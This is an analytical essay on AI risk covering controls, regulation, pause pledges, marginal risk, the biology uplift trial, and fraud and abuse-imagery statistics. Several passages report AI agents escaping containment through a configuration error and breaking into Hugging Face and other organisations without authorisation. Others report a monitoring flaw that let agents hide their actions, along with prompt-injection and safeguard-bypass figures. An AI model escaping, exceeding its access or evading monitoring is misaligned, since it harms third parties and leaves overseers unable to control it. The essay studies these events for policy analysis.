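| Competition to develop and release AI quickly | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 18% | 11% |

The experts evidently agree with the defender that controls would help, but they also believe that affordable controls would leave about three-fifths of the risk from concentrated power. These figures are averages of personal opinion, and Saeri and colleagues described the measures so briefly that each expert may have pictured different ones. The estimates are therefore better evidence of which risks experts think are hard to control than of how likely a catastrophe is.

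The defender's reply broadens the claim to cover almost anything. If treaties count as controls, one could say that railways were dangerous in 1914 only because Europe lacked a treaty on mobilisation, or that coal is dangerous only without controls on the climate. Both may be true, but neither helps anyone decide what to do. The reply also worsens the problem with the word "proper", because after any structural harm someone can describe a law or treaty that would have prevented it.

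The wider claim is also much less reassuring, because it depends on international agreements that nobody can put in place alone. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, countries need to agree on the problem and on what limits to set, then find a way to monitor compliance and credibly punish violations. There is no world authority to do this for them. A control that depends on rivals' restraint lasts only as long as every rival holds back. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, told an interviewer that America would probably build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed.

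The claim becomes informative again when it names a particular control, such as a law that obliges social networks to let users switch off the ranking algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment is close to a test of such a law. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their political views, probably because the algorithm had already led them to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was off. An off switch would therefore do little to prevent the algorithm's political influence on the 76% of participants who were already using the ranked feed when the study began.

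### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is false as a claim about how AI *can* do harm, unless "accident" means any harm that nobody wanted. It is much more accurate as a description of the serious harm AI has done so far. The feed is real but its measured effects are modest, the nuclear example is hypothetical, and the market crash is invented. The worst documented cases, from the undressed photographs to the break-in at Hugging Face, all involved misuse or a malfunction. The record probably exaggerates this pattern, because crashes and hacks have a date and a victim that people can report, unlike a slow loss of privacy or a growing monopoly.

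Leaving out structural risk is a bigger problem for the argument that AI poses little danger than for the argument that it is dangerous. Structural risk only adds another route to serious harm, and one open route is enough to show that AI is dangerous. But anyone arguing that AI poses little danger has to rule out every route, so even perfect controls on misuse and accidents would not be enough.

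## Whether the controls exist and work

Premise 3 is that proper controls are, or will be, in place. Perfect controls on misuse and accidents would not reduce structural risk, but they would prevent most of the serious harm that AI has done so far. How close anyone is to such controls depends on how widely the existing ones apply and how well they work. A strict law may cover only a few companies, and a filter that every chatbot has may be easy to get past.

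### What the law requires

By late 2026 the rules for AI were a mixture of laws in force, laws with a later start and promises.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, steps to assess and reduce serious risks | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Suppliers and users of, for example, hiring software | Testing, records and human oversight | Delayed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
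| New York's RAISE Act | The largest developers | Public safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Starts in January 2027 |
| An Illinois employment law | Employers | No use of AI that discriminates in hiring or promotion | In force since January 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission had no power to enforce them. It can now demand information, test a model, fine the developer or order the model off the European market. The high-risk rules cover many of the uses that affect ordinary people most, and the first of them were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, which The National Law Review reported in July, delayed them by 16 months.

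The United States has no comparable federal law. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), Congress has not regulated AI, and President Donald Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails. The White House accord follows that approach, and no court can enforce it.

A list of AI laws understates how much AI is regulated, because older laws apply to it too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were enormously important and also did damage. They argue that most high-risk sectors already have heavy regulation that applies whether or not a product contains AI, and that this slows the use of AI where mistakes do the most harm.

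Unsafe products can still reach users. The health-software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

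Other controls are introduced only after the harm. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. The crash led to new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Premise 3 covers such later controls with the words "or will be", but the circuit breakers did not help investors who had already lost money in the crash.

### Models that anyone can copy

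Open-weight models are hard to control even with a strict law. When someone uses a chatbot over the internet, the text passes through the company's computers, so the company can filter it, record it and close the user's account. People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, with no account to close and no filter unless they install one. A regulator can forbid a developer to publish a model, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

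Training a model to refuse harmful requests before it is published doesn't solve the problem. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report, describes how people can adapt open-weight models to get round the built-in controls. Some have already retrained image models to produce illegal content. Developers are also trying to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but a limited amount of extra training can often restore it, which means, by the test suggested earlier, that the knowledge was only masked.

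Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a closed model becomes good at finding a new kind of software flaw in January. With that lag, its safeguards are a serious obstacle until about May, when an open-weight model can do the same. After that they mainly stop people who don't know about the open model or can't run it.

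The second group may be large, because the biggest models need expensive hardware. An open-weight model can also match a closed one on average while lagging in a particular dangerous skill. But skilled and well-funded misusers are the most likely to have the hardware, so the controls are probably weakest against the people who could do the most harm.

### Whether safety pays

Companies might install good controls without any law if unsafe products cost them money. Narayanan and Kapoor find some support for this in self-driving cars. Waymo was known for caution and openness, and it also led on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Critics often accuse Tesla of using its customers as test drivers, and it faces lawsuits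 and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how much Tesla's attitude will hurt the company.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped self-driving car companies succeed. Four companies are too few to show this, and Waymo could also afford to go slowly because its parent, Alphabet, was rich. The clearest causal link involves a regulator, since losing its licence was a big reason Cruise fell behind, but nobody needs a licence to release a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, raced to the bottom on safety until regulation made them bear the costs.

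Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as an example of a market that, unlike the car market, did not reward safety. Platforms competed to make feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, with TikTok putting pressure on the rest, and regulators were slow to act. They give two reasons for the difference. People can fairly easily trace a crash to a faulty car, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about what feeds do to people. Society has also had more than a century to develop expectations about transport safety. In the early decades of motoring, people did not think manufacturers were responsible for safety.

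Some accidents with AI agents are easy to identify, but others seem to go unnoticed by their victims. The break-in at Hugging Face had a known date, victim and culprit. But OpenAI's review of its models' activity since then has led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It isn't clear how many of them had noticed, and the two victims that Anthropic first contacted had not. If victims learn of a break-in mainly from the company responsible, customers and courts can punish only the companies that look for such incidents and disclose them, so a developer that never checks its records may keep a better reputation than one that does.

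### Promises to pause

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do, which was a more demanding rule than most governments had. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception is most likely to apply during a race, when competitors are close behind and a pause would be most useful but also most damaging to the company's position.

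Yet both leading companies paused some of their work later that year. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

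These decisions are evidence against the cynical view that no company will ever give up an advantage. But they are weaker controls than Anthropic's old pledge would have been if the company had kept it, because the pledge set a condition in advance, while the companies chose when to begin and end the pauses. Anthropic's new pause also applies to release, but several of the worst accidents with agents happened earlier, during training or testing.

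OpenAI's decision to end its pause shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such decisions. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI tightened security, barred its models from the internet during training and had teams of agents try to break out. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had uncovered several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

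Anthropic let outsiders see more, but the public saw much less than they did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgment.

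When a control depends on a threshold, it matters a great deal who decides that a model has reached it, and METR and Anthropic also read the warning signs differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based the later statement on what it expected from future models.

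Companies that want to slow down together also risk antitrust suits. One filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that much of the coordination took place on 12 September, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to cooperate. They also argue that a slowdown would give paying subscribers less for their money.

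Two months later, four non-profit groups sued for the opposite. ABC News reports that they asked a California court to stop those four companies and Meta from developing or deploying new models. They are suing under a state unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Such an order would be stricter than any rule in the table, but so far it is only a request. Amodei does not want to rely only on voluntary restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes principles for legislation and writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

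### Harm that a model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that safeguards could ever be the main defence against misuse, even if every developer installed them, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. They give the example of a fraudster who looks through the public posts of an employee at a large company, uses a model to write a persuasive email, and later exploits the account that the email helped to compromise. A marketing team might ask for much the same email. The fraudster's request is harmful because of how it is combined with the other steps, which are not part of the model's input.

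More information about users could help a model assess their intentions, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would require extensive access to personal information, which thieves could then try to extract. They conclude that the main defences must be downstream of the model. For email fraud, these include filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training.

The GTG-1002 spies fit this argument, since they got past Claude's training by hiding the purpose of their tasks. The Grok case doesn't fit, because a request to undress a stranger in a photograph is plainly harmful without further context, and three rival chatbots refused such requests. The argument is therefore strongest for skills that honest people also need, such as writing and programming. It is weaker where the output itself is the harm, and there a downstream defence may come too late. An email filter can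 stop a scam before anyone reads it, but once a humiliating picture has been posted in reply to someone, a moderator can only take it down.

Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to keep using safeguards. They say safeguards have reduced biased and harmful outputs and hinder casual misusers, but are "extremely brittle" against deliberate misuse. According to MeriTalk (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published tests in November 2026 in which it bypassed the safeguards of four leading chatbots and obtained information that could help an attacker.

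A safeguard can look strong in a single test and still fail against a persistent attacker. Help Net Security reports that attackers who use prompt injection, which is feeding a model text that overrides its instructions, succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%. The safeguard would stop about 93% of single attempts, but someone who made 30 attempts would have about a seven in eight chance of getting through at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the true odds may be worse for the defender.

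Developers respond by layering filters, so that an attack has to get past several. All of the filters can still fail, and in some tests they did when attackers targeted each one in turn.

### Resilience or restriction

Some attacks will get past any safeguard, so Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their hopes in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their 2026 essay on extraordinary government intervention develops the case using computer security as a model. On the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing repairs, while governments did not restrict computers. Attackers had free access to tools that found flaws far faster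 than any human, but defenders used them too and knew their own systems better.

The alternative is *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can get powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes nuclear weapons hard to build. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the scheme. If everybody relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one would affect every product built on it.

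They accept that AI poses risks of misuse and that the next few years will not be smooth by default. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. Australia's old Medicare portal was a similarly weakly defended system. They want AI to help such places find their own flaws, and they want suppliers to screen synthetic DNA orders more thoroughly.

They also admit that governments have not done nearly enough of this. They call the policy response so far "underwhelming" and agree with the old complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing disasters such as pandemics. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they don't think the US federal government is good at any of this. So by their own account, the controls they consider most important are largely missing, and their position supports "will be" in premise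 3 only if governments improve.

The journalist Derek Thompson doubts that the usual pattern will hold. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he praises Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay as one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI and agrees that the economic evidence so far looks normal, but he asks what would happen if AI began to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson thinks that AI can acquire dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies restricting what companies may release. They complain that he doesn't say which restrictions he has in mind.

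There is some evidence for Thompson's worry about speed. ETV Bharat reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model, so the speedup is well short of the self-improvement Thompson describes. Faster progress would make resilience harder, because hospitals don't replace their computer systems faster when models improve faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society adopts new technology slowly, but as they acknowledge, this is little reassurance here, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

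But speed is also a problem for restriction. If open-weight models stay four months behind, limiting access to the best closed models gives defenders about four months to prepare, however quickly those models improve. The two approaches are easier to combine than the debate suggests, because a developer can give its new model to defenders first, and they can use the delay to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricted access might help in the short run. They disagree with Thompson mainly about the longer run, when a government that relied on restriction would have to keep extending it to new models and developers.

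### The climber and the chalk

So far the worry has been that controls are missing or weak. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that effective ones could make things worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

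1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

If all four premises are true, we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise. They exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so nothing that AI agents did in 2026 comes close to qualifying.

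The first premise holds only if the chance of failure stays high enough for long enough. At a steady 10% a year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years is over 99%. But if safety improved fast enough to halve the yearly chance each year, starting from 10%, the chance of ever having a failure would be only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety also has to keep ahead of growing danger. If the damage from a failure doubled every year while its chance halved, the expected damage each year would stay about the same. They doubt that safety can improve that fast for long, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and because it gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while destruction needs no precision. Their doubts are plausible, but they don't show that failure is certain.

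A bigger weakness of the second premise is that it covers only the first failure. Suppose AI gains one unit of power each year and a failure does damage equal to its power (the numbers are invented). The chance of failure each year is one in two without safety measures and one in ten with them. On average, the first failure comes in year 2 without the measures and in year 10 with them, so the later one does five times as much damage. But if development continues after each failure, the expected total damage over 20 years is 105 without the measures and only 21 with them.

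The argument therefore works only if the first failure stops AI development, or at least slows it a great deal. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but an AI system keeps its abilities after an accident, and OpenAI was training its most capable models again within weeks of the September escape. A disaster that killed 10,000 people might have a more lasting effect. Narayanan and Kapoor note that safety fears caused a backlash that severely limited nuclear power in many countries. But people who believe such a disaster would make the world stop could argue for stopping beforehand, which would save the 10,000 lives.

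The third premise is true of some controls and not others. For example, OpenAI's security work before it resumed training allowed the company to carry on building more powerful models. DNA screening and email filters, by contrast, reduce the damage if something goes wrong, however powerful the AI is. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such measures can be valuable, but warn that they may also encourage companies to build more powerful AI, since AI that seems safe attracts investment.

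They also warn that a measure can do harm by making the date of failure less predictable. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure that is certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If a measure makes it equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8, the average date is still year 5, but the average damage rises to 34. The measure could still be worth taking if it also reduced the damage from a failure in any given year. If it halved that damage, the average would be 17.

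## The case that present risks are modest

Someone can accept that the controls on AI have large gaps and still think the danger is modest for now. A gap matters only if it leads to harm, and the harm so far looks small compared with the harm people do to one another without AI. Fraudsters wrote convincing emails long before chatbots existed, so on this view we should ask how many *more* people lose their savings because chatbots can write such emails.

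People can argue that present risks are modest without denying that AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor, often cited for this view, accept the danger of misuse but argue that people's exposure to AI is limited. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from using it rather than developing it.

They argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. In their list of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like), but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or about two to 17 minutes of an eight-hour day, averaged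 over all workers.

Those figures are old by AI standards, and the argument applies better to hospitals than to agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, with no customer involved.

### What AI adds to an old danger

*Marginal risk* is the risk that AI adds beyond what people could do without it. Suppose scam emails cheat 1,000 people in a city each year. Fraudsters then start using chatbots, and the number rises to 1,050. If nothing else has changed, the marginal harm is 50 additional victims a year, even if chatbots wrote every email.

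*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. The steps work for other AI systems too. The paper applies them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Fake intimate images of real people |
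|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| Describe the risk without the model | Attackers already have free tools that search for flaws | People have long used Photoshop, and an earlier bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Describe the existing defences | Defenders search for flaws first, pay for reports of them and layer their protections | Platforms can remove images, but the software has spread widely |
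| Look for evidence that the model adds risk | No known success by malicious users | Vast numbers of images, tools that beginners can use, and several real incidents |
| Ask how easily new defences could cope | Models also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Defence is hard, because many of the models run on a laptop or phone |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | The balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically as models improve | People will go on misusing published models even if later ones are safer |

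"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for non-consensual intimate images. Anyone arguing that AI's risks are modest therefore has to make the case for each harm separately. The surge of sexualized images made with Grok two years later fits the paper's judgment about images, since output jumped even though undressing websites already existed.

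Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found that six had not completed all the steps. They said this made the studies insufficient to show that open models add risk, but did not make them wrong. The studies offer little reassurance either, because a study that never measured the existing risk can't show that AI adds little to it.

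The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before. A developer who compares its model only with the previous one will always find a small increase, but after ten models the risk will be about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Marginal risk has been central to the debate about biological weapons because much of the information a chatbot could give a would-be attacker is already online. Two studies that Kapoor and colleagues cite found that language models did not significantly improve access to this information compared with the internet. Information may not be the main obstacle either. Making a virus also requires keeping cells alive and uncontaminated, which is hard to learn from text.

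Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The stand-in virus is not known to cause disease.

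The main test was whether people could complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This study is probably the best evidence for the modest view. It measured how well people did hands-on work, whereas most tests of AI in biology measure how well a model answers questions. The classifiers were off, so they did not cause the low success rate by blocking requests. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and the AI users' opinion of the models' helpfulness fell over the weeks.

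Researchers call a difference significant when chance alone would rarely produce one that large. The trial found no significant difference, but it had only nine successes in total, so chance could easily have hidden a real effect. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half.

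Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting far more successes, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing with AI.

The researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but their model gave an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Other results also favored the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller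 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones.

The trial therefore supports the claim that present risks are modest, but not that there are none. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not triple a beginner's chance of success at a typical task. The result applies less to trained biologists, who can tell when a model is wrong. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, as a real attacker would. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the big AI developers set up, though Hong and colleagues say their funders had no authority over the trial's design.

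### Fraud by the billion

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) publishes official totals for reported fraud, and its report on 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, victims filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losses of $893 million. The table shows those losses alongside all reported losses of the same type. Most of its figures come from an IC3 brochure.

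| Type of crime | Losses where the victim mentioned AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Fake job candidates and other employment fraud | almost $13 million | $363 million | under 4% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Personal data breaches | $19 million | $1.3 billion | 1% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment) | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
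| Fake technical or customer support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| All online crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

The AI losses equal about 5% of losses to fraud alone, which HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts at more than $17.7 billion. By either measure, about 95% or more of the money was lost in cases where nobody mentioned AI. Existing defences also work on fraud whether or not it involves AI. In 2025 the IC3 team that asks banks to freeze stolen money stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion it pursued.

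The true share is probably higher, because IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, and a person who falls for a fluent email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its figures may be too low.

Many victims also never report a fraud. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimates the true losses in 2025 at $148 billion, including $6.3 billion from fraud that used AI. Both numbers are alarming, but each is about seven times the FBI's figure, so AI's share of the losses doesn't change. This suggests that the Federation multiplied everything by the same factor.

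None of these totals measures marginal risk. If fraudsters would have stolen 80% of the $893 million with older methods, AI added less than $180 million to losses. But if AI played an unnoticed part in half of all investment fraud losses, or $4.3 billion, and made those losses 25% larger than they would otherwise have been, it added about $860 million through investment fraud alone. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the FBI's data can't show which is closer to the truth.

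### Abuse imagery and deaths

The figures for child sexual abuse material vary even more with what one counts. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports for the whole United States, received 21.3 million in 2025. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 1.5 million of them, or 7%, had some link to generative AI. But Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of those after detecting possible abuse images in AI training data, and its reports contained nothing that police could use to find an offender or a victim.

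An earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page also gave 1.5 million for the year. The later version gives "more than 400,000" (about 2% of all reports), apparently because it leaves out Amazon's reports. Some 182,000 reports, or just under 1%, involved someone possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. In most of these, users put an existing abuse file into an AI tool without typing any request. Only about 7,000 reports, or 0.03%, clearly concerned users who had generated or possessed such material.

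The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, examines the images themselves. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025, or 1%, were AI-generated. But IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) reports 3,443 AI-generated videos, more than 260 times as many as in 2024. They made up about 5% of the criminal videos the foundation confirmed in 2025, and 65% of them showed the most severe category of abuse, compared with 43% of videos involving real children.

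The number of AI-generated child sexual abuse images seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos surged. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, up 14% on the year before. That implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them images.

The foundation warns that AI images, despite their 1% share, can be just as harmful as other images, because offenders often train their models on pictures of real victims. Children's own reports also suggest a larger problem than the image count does. In 2025, children made 1,894 reports to a British service that removes sexual images of them, and in 397 of those, about a fifth, they believed that at least some of the imagery was fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* records 420 more reports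 of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, roughly double the 2025 pace. The children may sometimes be wrong, and "fake" includes ordinary photo editing.

Deaths are the hardest harm to count. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who took their own lives after criminals blackmailed them for money over sexual images. It has also seen blackmailers use AI to make an explicit picture when a child refused to send one, but it doesn't say how many of the deaths involved AI. Official death records classify a suicide by its method, so they can't show what part a chatbot played. Any total has to come from lawsuits and press reports. No court has decided what caused the death in the best-known cases, those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

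### Counting reports is not measuring a rate

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors build largely from news stories, tries to list AI "harms or near harms" of every kind. By September 2026 its numbering had almost reached 1,700. That is a small number for a technology with hundreds of millions of users, and people sometimes cite it as reassurance, though others cite the database's growth as a warning.

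Neither use is sound. The entries at the top of the database's home page that month included a medical transcription tool that had wrongly recorded a patient as taking illegal drugs, a student who had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three small boys in Zürich, and two policemen who had used a licence-plate camera network to follow women. Each counts as one incident. The attack took place in 2024, and the news report about one of the policemen dated from 2022. So a busy month in the database may only mean that someone added old cases.

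The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that uses software to search the world's news for stories about AI. It sorts them into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. Its count therefore rises when journalists become more interested in AI, even if nothing else changes. It also misses harms that nobody writes about, such as a biased program quietly rejecting a job applicant.

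Reporting laws can greatly change the number of recorded harms. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 323% more reports of child sex trafficking in 2025 than in 2024, and it attributes the rise to a 2024 law that requires companies to report such cases. The number of children exploited by traffickers may hardly have changed.

Calculating a rate of harm from a count of AI incidents requires knowing how many people or uses could have produced a harm, and what fraction of the harms was counted. Both numbers are mostly guesses.

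### One in a million

A low rate can still produce a large total. Suppose, as an illustration, that chatbots cause one serious harm a week per million users. If 1.2 billion people use chatbots each week, that would be 1,200 serious harms a week, or about 62,000 a year.

Each user would still be quite safe, with about a one in 19,000 chance of harm over a year. An office of 500 people would have its first case after 38 years on average, so most managers would never see one and might call chatbots safe. At the same rate, a regulator who dealt with all the victims would see 1,200 new ones every week and might call chatbots a menace.

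The death rate per mile on American roads is low, but Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so nearly 40,000 people die in crashes annually.

Someone who thinks present risks are modest can reply that 1,200 victims a week is a gross figure. If 1,100 of them would have come to the same harm without a chatbot, chatbots add only 100 victims. If chatbots also persuade 150 other people a week to get help in time, they prevent more harm than they add. But the 1,100 and the 150 are invented, like the original rate, and anyone who relies on them for reassurance needs evidence for them too.

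### The bug that did not bite

Harm may also be low because precautions are working. The better a society prepares for a danger, the more exaggerated the danger looks afterwards, which is known as the *preparedness paradox*. The standard example is the year-2000 bug. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by the usual estimates, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived.

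People still disagree about why the millennium bug caused so little disruption. Sceptics point out that countries that had done much less to prepare, such as Italy and Russia, also had a quiet New Year. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. The bug could do harm where it survived. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results. Both sides may be partly right, since people can waste a lot of money guarding against a real danger.

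The paradox weakens some of the reassuring evidence about AI more than the rest. The fraud totals come from a world that already has email filters, bank checks and chatbots that refuse some requests, so they measure only the risk that remains with those controls in place. Hong and colleagues ran their trial without the classifiers, so this objection applies to it much less.

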